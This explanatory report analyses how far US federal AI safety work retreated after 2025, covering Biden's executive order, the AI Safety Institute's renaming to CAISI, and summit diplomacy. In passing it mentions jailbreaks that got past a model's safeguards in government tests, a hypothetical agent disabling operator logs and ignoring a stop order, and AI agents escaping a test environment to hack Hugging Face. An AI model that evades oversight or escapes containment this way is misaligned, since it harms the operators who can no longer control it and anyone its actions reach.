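# How complete was the US federal retreat from AI safety after 2025?

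## Federal AI safety work at the end of 2024, and how to measure a retreat

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The US federal government took on a larger share of that work in 2023. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, and within days his administration announced an institute to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and in June his commerce secretary renamed the institute.

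How far the federal government retreated depends on what it was doing before. At the end of 2024, it required developers of the largest models to report to it, ran a small testing institute with no statutory basis, had published the results of two pre-release model tests, and had issued a good deal of nonbinding guidance.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the officials who run federal departments. The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), a primer for Congress, that an order has the force of law only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. A president who wants to require something of private companies will usually need a power delegated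 by Congress.

Executive orders are quick to issue and easy to undo. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed this in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) gives this example and adds that an order cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. An order can also fail to achieve its aim. In his first week in office, Obama ordered the first steps towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, which was still open fifteen years later.

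Revoking an executive order cancels the president's instruction, but it does not by itself close an office, withdraw a published guideline or remove a power that an agency holds by statute. So the revocation on January 20, 2025 does not establish what the agencies did next.

### What Biden ordered in October 2023

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities in eight policy areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. Much of this, such as faster visas for foreign AI experts,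 had little to do with AI safety in the sense given above.

The safety provisions centered on what Biden's drafters called a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. They gave three examples:

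- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

People now usually call the last of these "loss of control," so federal policy included this concern from the start, alongside weapons and hacking.

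Section 4.2 was the provision that bound companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make demands of industry for national defense. Biden told the Commerce Department to require developers of such models to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) physically and digitally, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until Commerce settled on a better definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about twelve days to reach the main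 model threshold.

This provision only required companies to inform the government. They did not have to pass a test or wait for approval before releasing a model. Harris and Jaikaran noted that the threshold was also above most models then in use, citing an estimate that put OpenAI's GPT-4 just under it. The provision applied to few models in its first year, but it would have mattered more with each new generation.

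Most of the remaining safety provisions gave agencies tasks, some of which were not due until after Biden had left office. Agencies had until January 22, 2025, two days after the revocation, to review whether data they planned to release could help someone build weapons. White House guidance on labeling the government's own AI-generated content was due that June. Biden also made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", standard wording that meant agencies had to fund the work from budgets Congress had set.

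### The US AI Safety Institute

The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It was not a regulator and could not block the release of an AI model. Elizabeth Kelly was its director, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as head of AI safety (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

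Federal AI safety work was small at the end of 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the think tank CSIS, put the staff of the more established national institutes at roughly 20 to 30 people each, and the British institute's yearly budget at about $65 million. The American institute got $10 million for fiscal year 2024, in a budget that cut NIST as a whole by more than 10 percent, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Robusto, 2025), a memo from an advocacy group that wanted more funding. NIST had asked for another $47.7 million for the institute and related AI work in fiscal 2025. That request was still pending in January 2025. The Senate committee had backed it in full, but the House proposal would have given NIST $83.5 million less than its overall request.

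Congress had not written the institute into law either. In October 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter urging it to do so before the end of the year. Without a statute, the institute existed at the discretion of the executive branch, and the next administration was free to reshape it.

The institute's access to models depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on August 29, 2024. The institute would receive major new models before and after their release, do joint research with the companies on evaluating them, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The agreements were memoranda of understanding and not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S.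 AI Safety Institute*. They also did not provide for telling the public what the tests found, and they left out other frontier companies, a gap that the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kelly had told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with the institute on testing, but the institute announced signed agreements with only these two that day.

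Two joint tests with the UK institute followed before the year ended, first of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then of OpenAI's o1. For the hacking and programming tasks, the testers ran each model as an agent. A program sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model reasoned in writing and proposed an action, which the program executed in an isolated computer environment before sending back the result. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, with the best comparison model in parentheses.

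| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks (UK) | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |

These are modest differences on small sets of tasks. On the 40 public challenges, Claude solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The result on safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests, was more telling. The American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering). They did not run this test on o1. Neither the Claude evaluation nor the o1 evaluation had a section on whether the model would deceive its overseers or resist their control,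 although Biden's definition had specifically named this.

In their technical report on Claude, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was safe or fit for release. They had limited time, and they expected ordinary users to find better ways to draw out the model's abilities and defeat its safeguards. Anthropic saw the first findings before it released the model, and the public saw them four weeks after the release.

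On November 20, 2024, a day after publishing the Claude results, the institute announced Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests and run joint exercises on nuclear, chemical and biological risks, cyberattack, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Experts from several of these bodies helped with the o1 test that autumn. Security agencies were already part of federal AI safety work under Biden, so their presence in later years is weak evidence of a change of direction.

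### Safety and security

Much of the later argument depends on two overlapping terms, "AI safety" and "AI security." In 2026, the Congressional Research Service described AI safety as including, for example, work to align models with human values, and AI security as protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. Officials often use "security" more broadly, to also include attacks and weapons that AI makes possible.

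If a company's AI agent switches off the logs its operators rely on and continues a task they have told it to stop, it has created a safety problem without any attack. Foreign spies copying the weights of a well-behaved model from a developer's servers is a security problem. Some cases involve both. If a user with no training persuades a model to bypass its safeguards and gets working instructions for a pathogen, the result is a weapons threat, and the model has also failed to behave as its makers intended. The jailbreak tests on Claude likewise concern both safety and security.

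Some people count bias and misinformation as AI safety. Biden's order dealt with both, while the institute confined itself to the risks of advanced systems. An official who rejects "AI safety" may therefore mean discrimination rules, the institute's testing, or fears about losing control of AI, and we have to look at what the agencies did to tell which. A government that replaces the word "safety" with "security" can keep its pathogen tests unchanged but stop testing for AI agents that ignore their operators.

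### Six yardsticks

*Legal duties* are obligations that a developer cannot decline. The main one at the end of 2024 was the reporting duty. Losing it without a replacement would be a retreat even if every company kept sharing the same information voluntarily. A voluntary program of any size does not count as a legal duty, because a company can leave it when its cooperation matters most.

The measures for *testing of models* are which companies take part, how many of their models the government examines, whether it examines them before release, and how much time and access the testers get. The starting point is low, at two company agreements and two published reports.

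The *range of risks* should be measured separately because the government could run more tests while covering fewer risks. Biden's order covered weapons, hacking and loss of control, as well as fraud, discrimination and privacy. The institute's tests were already much narrower. The Biden administration had published no tests for deception, so it would be unfair to accuse the next administration of dropping them, but it is fair to ask whether it started any as models grew more capable.

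*Research* means finding out why models behave as they do and how to test them properly, and turning the answers into guidance. In a presentation, NIST staff listed five products of the order: guidance on the misuse of dual-use models, guidance on generative AI, guidance on protecting training data, a plan for work on standards abroad, and free software for testing how models respond to attacks. The misuse guidance was unfinished; it had reached a second public draft, in which NIST still described its contents as "voluntary guidelines".

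*Independence and openness* concern whether testers can reach unwelcome conclusions and whether outsiders can read them. Early in 2024, in VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*, Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, praised the choice of NIST because its staff are career employees and so "not at the whims of whoever is in power". That was optimistic, because the institute had no statute behind it. The early record on openness was decent but incomplete. The institute published its methods and scores, but the British side withheld its biology results from both tests.

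The last measure is *cooperation abroad*. By November 2024 the United States had a testing partnership with Britain and had launched an international network of safety institutes with nine other members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In the network's first technical exercise, according to NIST, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, mainly to learn how to run a test together. Two of the benchmarks were so easy for current models that they were probably no longer informative.

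A government can move in opposite directions on these yardsticks because different people control them and they require different resources. A president can end a duty that rests on an executive order without anyone's consent. Testing requires skilled staff, money and cooperation from companies, which an administration hostile to regulation may find easier to get once the duties are gone. Giving the NSA more of the work could bring in better hackers and classified knowledge of real attacks, but keep the reports from the public. The yardsticks also have no common unit. Someone who fears a cyberattack on the power grid might gladly give up published results for deeper testing of hacking skills, but someone who fears loss of control would gain little from that trade if nobody was testing for it.

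## The view that Washington repudiated AI safety

Within two months of returning to office, Trump had cancelled Biden's AI order, and his vice president had told foreign leaders that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The US AI Safety Institute had lost its director, and NIST had removed "AI safety" from the terms it set for research partners. Many observers concluded that the new administration had rejected the goal of AI safety, not only Biden's approach to it.

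In February, Axios (2025) reported on the coming staff cuts under a headline about AI safety "dying" in government. In the story, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that losing so many technical employees would "gravely undermine our ability to ensure America leads in AI". Jim Secreto, a former deputy chief of staff to Biden's commerce secretary, said that cutting AI safety staff "would be a mistake". *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the London defense think tank RUSI, describes a chill in the field after that month's Paris summit.

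The Axios headline went further than the people in the story. Carson appealed to American leadership in AI, which was the administration's own goal. Secreto accepted that Trump might want a different policy, and asked him to keep the people who could carry it out. Neither claimed that federal testing had stopped, and in February 2025 nobody could have known whether it would. The argument that Washington repudiated AI safety rests on a pattern of acts. Each has a harmless explanation on its own, but they came close together and all suggested a turn away from AI safety, and Trump was still dismissing the fears behind it in September 2026.

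### Two orders in January 2025

Trump had campaigned on repealing Order 14110. The Republican platform of 2024 described it as hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* listed Senator Ted Cruz, the incoming chair of the commerce committee, among the order's vocal critics, and reported that JD Vance had told a Senate hearing that too much regulation would help only established companies. But people could oppose the order without opposing the institute, which the big AI companies still wanted Congress to make permanent.

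The legal database CounselStack traces the revocation to item (ggg) in section 2 of Executive Order 14148, a bulk repeal of Biden-era actions that Trump signed on January 20, 2025. The item is one line long and includes no reasons. Trump did not revoke all of Biden's AI policy that day. An order on AI infrastructure, which Biden had signed six days earlier, stayed in force until July 23.

Trump gave his reasons three days later in *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He wrote that the United States had to develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He made American dominance in AI the policy, to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and asked officials to write an action plan. They also had to immediately review what agencies had done under Biden's order. According to the summary in *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To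 American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the AI policy database ETO AGORA, they would suspend or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy.

Those who see a repudiation can point out that Trump's stated purpose for federal AI policy did not include preventing accidents or keeping models under control, which Biden's drafters had written into their definition of a dangerous model. But the review put only work that conflicted with the new policy at risk, and national security was part of that policy. An official could justify testing whether a model helps people build biological weapons as easily under Trump's order as under Biden's. Work on fairness was much harder to defend. Tests for loss of control fell somewhere in between, since Trump had neither asked for them nor ruled them out.

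### Staff cuts and deleted words at NIST

In the third week of February 2025, people at NIST told reporters to expect 497 job losses, and said that these would leave its AI Safety Institute "gutted". Probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and easy to dismiss, expected to go first. The AI Safety Institute was little more than a year old and had many recent hires, so a government-wide drive to fire probationary employees would have hurt it whatever the White House thought of its work. The 497 jobs also included people working on semiconductor production, and were many times the institute's whole staff.

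Fortune (2025) pointed out that gutting the institute would fit Trump's dislike of his predecessor's policies but conflict with what his new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said. At his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their grasp of AI. Axios described the administration as moving in a "haphazard way" and noted that other agencies had let staff go and then brought them back.

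The firings that followed in March were smaller, several dozen across NIST, and the institute survived and was renamed in June. Its head, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced in February that she would step down, as NBC News recalled in *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. These events are weak evidence that anyone set out to destroy federal safety work. They are better evidence of indifference, because an administration that valued its model testers could have said early on that their jobs were safe.

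The change of wording in March is harder to explain as an accident. Wired's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models* (2025) compared the institute's new instructions to its outside research partners with the old ones. NIST had deleted "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It had also dropped the task of developing tools to authenticate content, track its origin and label AI-generated material. NIST now asked partners to prioritize reducing ideological bias, "to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

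That last phrase comes almost word for word from Order 14179, so someone at NIST was evidently revising the instructions to match the president's stated policy. Most of the deletions concern bias and misinformation, which the institute's model tests had never covered. But NIST also removed "AI safety", which a wish to drop fairness work does not explain. The instructions matter less than they might seem to, because they told outside partners which skills to bring, not the institute's own staff which tests to run. The only concrete task Wired found missing was the content-labeling work.

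The National (2026) reported that at the end of May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organizations that help it develop guidelines. It is now the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the group would now focus on innovation and adoption, in keeping with Trump's action plan. But it also gave the consortium six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI, which is close to what a safety consortium would do.

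### The Paris summit of February 2025

Governments had met twice before to discuss advanced AI, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and both times they concentrated on its dangers. France, which hosted the third meeting, had changed the focus before the Americans arrived. It invited about 100 countries, added days of scientific and cultural events, and presented the meeting as a counterpart to the UN climate conferences, as the RUSI commentary describes. Researchers who study technology and democracy judged in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) that attention had moved almost entirely away from safety.

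Vance led the American delegation to the Paris AI summit. It included Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy but nobody from the AI Safety Institute's technical staff, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation won't include AI Safety Institute staff*. The Star's version of the same Reuters story, *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), cites three sources for this, two of them close to the planning. Only three months earlier, the institute had launched an international network of such bodies. Leaving its experts at home made some sense for a summit about investment, but it also meant the other institutes had no American counterpart to talk to in Paris.

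"I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vice President Vance began on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) read this as a vision that put innovation above regulation and international accords. Critics remembered a later line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." In the passage printed by The Washington Times (2025), Vance went on to say that it would be won by building, and he mentioned power plants and chip factories. The law firm Mintz's summary, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), lists his four priorities: American AI should be the world's gold standard, governments should avoid excessive regulation, developers should keep ideological bias out of their systems, and AI should develop in a way that is good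 for workers.

None of the four is about weapons, accidents or loss of control. Vance acknowledged in passing that safety concerns had not gone away, and he spent part of the speech on hostile governments. According to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military power, surveillance and propaganda, and promised that the administration would "block such efforts full stop". This is AI security in a fairly narrow sense, because the danger he described comes from foreign adversaries. He said nothing comparable about an American model that its own operators cannot control.

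Vance's admirers understood his speech much as his critics did. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precautionary regulation. But a government can refuse to regulate AI models and still test them, and Vance did not announce the end of any program. His speech could still influence what officials chose to do, and no statute protected the US AI Safety Institute.

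The summit's declaration was non-binding. Reuters had reported beforehand, in a story carried by Cyprus Mail (2025), that such a text was being prepared and that American agreement was in doubt. About 60 signatories endorsed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which supported wider access to AI, open competition, good outcomes for workers and attention to AI's energy use. They also wanted AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, but this was one phrase in a list, and they promised no new tests of frontier models. China signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain did not, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

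The United States and Britain refused to sign for different reasons. The best guide to the American reason is Vance's speech, in which he warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle a growing industry. According to a University of Arizona summary, he also welcomed collaboration abroad but opposed foreign rules for American companies. The British government said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security, so Britain refused partly because the text contained too little about danger. Days later it renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and, according to Fortune, said that the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation. The missing American signature is therefore poor evidence that Washington repudiated AI safety, and Vance's stated priorities are better evidence.

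### From the United Nations to New Delhi

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. NBC News, in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, contrasted his position with that of the many leaders there who wanted urgent collaboration. In Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a commentator approved of the message that the UN would not dictate American policy. That argument is about who should set the rules, and someone who cares a great deal about AI safety could accept it. The UN has no model testers of its own, and a government may reasonably doubt that 193 countries would agree on good rules.

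The argument is much weaker when applied to scientific advice. After the Bletchley summit, governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of evidence on the risks of advanced AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It makes no policy recommendations. The United States supported the first edition, prepared while Biden was in office, but withheld its support from the second in February 2026. That same month, it was one of only two countries to vote in the General Assembly against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI. Neither the report nor the panel can regulate American companies, so fear of foreign regulation does not fully explain these decisions. Declining to back them has little effect on the US and does little direct damage, but the two decisions are among the better evidence for the repudiation view. They get less attention than Vance's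 speech.

The United States stayed in the network of safety institutes. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety institutes" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The change follows similar renamings of the American and British institutes, and the new name describes the members' joint work fairly well, since they mostly compare ways of testing models. Membership keeps American testers in contact with their counterparts but commits Washington to very little. The American center was the network's first chair, so losing the leading role is a small retreat.

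At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios repeated that the administration rejected global governance of AI. The United States then signed the summit's declaration, along with Britain and China. Like the Paris text, the declaration was voluntary, and it dealt mainly with access, skills and economic growth. Signing it therefore shows no more about American attitudes to safety than refusing to sign the Paris text did. It does show that the administration was willing to sign a multilateral statement on AI when it found the wording acceptable.

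### Two tracks in the autumn of 2026

The dangers under discussion became less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN panel whose appointment the United States had opposed published an account of the episode just as the General Assembly opened, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On September 23 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Kratsios warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

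Trump had been blunter the day before, when he told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" and compared people who fear that AI will kill everyone to those who had warned about global warming. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the speech and an earlier social media post, in which Trump dismissed the existential threat from AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. He was answering Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had just asked companies to slow down. More than 20 mostly European governments had called for binding safety measures, but the United States and China withheld their support.

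In the same post, Trump claimed extensive criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Roytburg linked this claim to the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to the administration's part in stalling the release of the company's Mythos model. The Pentagon dispute fits the repudiation view only loosely, because it was about limits on how the military could use Anthropic's models. Penalizing a developer for such limits may discourage others from setting them, but it shows little about whether the government wants to know what a model can do. Delaying a model's release suggests at least some concern about its capabilities.

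Three days after the Security Council meeting, Washington and Beijing announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a three-day summit that produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the resulting working groups. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. Trump had recently begun to call AI "superintelligence".

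Describing the talks in a speech in New York on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would be able to alert each other promptly to serious incidents involving their models. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Express Tribune, *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks*, 2026). Ten days later, he counted an agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

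These subjects are close to the center of AI safety, even on a strict definition. An incident channel is useful for events like the one that hit Hugging Face, where nobody ordered an attack but another government might suspect that somebody had. But so far these are only promises. Bessent said that the two countries "are establishing" a channel and that he expected the exchanges. The two governments also have strong reasons to hide their worst incidents from each other.

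The day before Bessent's New York speech, President Emmanuel Macron had convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, to agree on a new text about AI safety and security. Unlike the 2025 declaration, this text cannot be easily dismissed. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The full version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from misalignment and loss of control. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to build in ways to shut down models under their control.

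Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign the Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six signatory countries on the first day and noted that China, Google and Meta were also missing. The Dutch government's list has nine countries, including Japan and Britain. In February 2025, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign an earlier text that said little about security. Britain signed the French Call, which has substantive content on security and loss of control, but the United States still did not. This is the best evidence that Washington did not reject the earlier text because it was vague. It does not prove that Washington objected to safety as such, because the Call also contains promises, such as strict compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, that this administration was likely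 to dislike on other grounds.

Washington has been more willing to join agreements about protecting technology. In mid-November it joined a nine-government effort to safeguard AI technologies and supply chains exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited by EconoTimes in *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Such an agreement may keep model weights and chips out of the wrong hands, but it does not help anyone find out whether a model will follow its operators' instructions.

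Cooperation abroad has shrunk since 2024 but has not ended. The United States led the institutes' network that year and is now an ordinary member. It has withdrawn its support from shared scientific assessments and stayed out of the one broad declaration in this period that dealt seriously with loss of control. "Repudiation" fairly describes its attitude to multilateral oversight but is too strong for safety cooperation as a whole, because the administration has kept its technical contacts and opened talks with the country whose models worry it most. If the incident channel works, it could prevent more harm than a US signature in Paris would have, though every other country would depend on what the two governments chose to share.

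## The view that the work went on as national security

Trump's officials and their supporters argue that Biden's AI agenda combined work on real dangers with speech policing and red tape. In their account, Trump got rid of the speech policing and red tape, and his Commerce Department kept testing for the real dangers under the name of national security. If they are right, renaming the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 was closer to a clean-up than to a retreat.

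### Speech, red tape and "x-risk evals"

Vance made the distinction in Paris while discussing Europe's rules for online platforms. He said it is one thing "to prevent a predator from preying on a child on the ..." and quite another to keep adults from reading an opinion that their government considers misinformation (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). The Daily Signal's *Vance outlines open forward looking AI agenda* (2025), a sympathetic account, also quotes his assurance that he did not want "all concerns about safety" to "go out the window". On this reading, he objected to people who used the word "safety" to control what others could say.

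Senator Cruz applied the same complaint to the institute. He wrote that its consortium had asked members to promote AI "fairness", and that the real aim was a framework for "policing speech considered objectionable by left-wing arbiters". His letter is printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. He said on another occasion, according to the committee's release *Sen. Cruz*, that the Biden administration had "volun-told" developers to let NIST test their products for misinformation and "harmful" speech.

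Cruz had a point about the wider agenda, which included discrimination and fairness. But his description does not fit the institute's two published model tests, neither of which scored a model's opinions. The complaint about red tape is also easy to overstate, because developers never had to wait for government permission.

The administration's treatment of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, better supports the defenders. Officials told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that Kratsios defended this before a House panel in January 2026, saying "political rhetoric" in NIST's work "devalues and corrupts" the rest of it. An official who wanted to stop work on weapons or loss of control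 would have had to cut other passages.

Kratsios had gone further six months earlier, on July 24, 2025, when he told a technology trade group that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety, according to FedScoop's report *Kratsios*. He singled out "x-risk evals", tests for dangers that could threaten all of humanity, and said "we kind of lost our way there". He wanted NIST to work out how to measure AI models properly and publish standards, and companies could then run whatever evaluations they liked.

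Kratsios was saying that the government should leave it to industry to test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. This is a different objection from Vance's and Cruz's, because such tests have nothing to do with censorship. His position was also hard to reconcile with the administration's own decisions. Lutnick had made model evaluation one of the center's main jobs seven weeks before, and the White House had given it more of that work in the AI Action Plan, published the previous day. By the middle of 2026 Kratsios was telling the House science committee that the center had to recruit talented people for "the important work of testing and evaluation of these models", and that this "does require resources", FedScoop reported. The official rationale was therefore not settled from the start, since at least one senior official came to support government testing, or at least stopped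 arguing against it in public.

### The Commerce statement of June 3, 2025

The AI Safety Institute's new name nearly kept the word "safety". On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited two sources for the planned name. One had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, Lutnick announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead.

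The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives his reason. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", then promised in the next sentence that CAISI would make sure their systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

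Carvão (2025), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick seems to free companies from national security standards while also holding them to such standards. On a charitable reading, he meant two different things. Biden had based his reporting requirement on a national defense law, and Lutnick may have seen that as a pretext for regulating an industry. The standards he wanted to keep would then be those that deal with actual threats. Lutnick did not say which of the institute's activities had amounted to censorship.

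The rest of the announcement is more concrete. CAISI would be the industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research, and it would have six tasks. The table pairs each task with the closest work the institute was doing, or had planned, in 2024.

| CAISI's task | Nearest equivalent in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Draft voluntary guidelines on misuse of models; a goal of spreading "the practices of AI safety" |
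| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic; tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
| Assess the abilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Tests of American models; nothing on competition among its published goals |
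| Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | None among its published goals |
| Develop and run tests with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the White House science office | The TRAINS taskforce |
| Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and secure American dominance of international standards | An international network of safety institutes |

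Lutnick kept most of the existing arrangements. The agreements remained voluntary, the center stayed inside NIST, and the security agencies continued to help with tests. CAISI's second task is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The 2024 tests had also covered hacking and biology. Lutnick would probably not have set these priorities if he had wanted to wind the institute down.

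The additions mostly concern rival countries. Two of the six tasks deal largely with foreign systems or competition, and a third turns the center's work abroad partly into advocacy for American companies. Testing a Chinese model for hidden flaws may well protect its users, but a report on which country leads in AI doesn't directly protect anyone. OpenAI had suggested a role like the center's as industry's point of contact in March 2025, when it proposed that the government turn the institute into a single "front door" for companies. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) describes this proposal as choosing speed over scrutiny. The role could also bring in more models for testing, because a company that gets useful help has a reason to come back.

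Lutnick removed the institute's stated purpose. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarizes the plan of May 2024, which began from the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. Its first goal was to advance that science. In the June 2025 announcement, the word "safety" occurs only in the institute's old name. The center still had to do research on "harnessing and securing" commercial systems, but it did not have to find out why a model might act against its operators' wishes.

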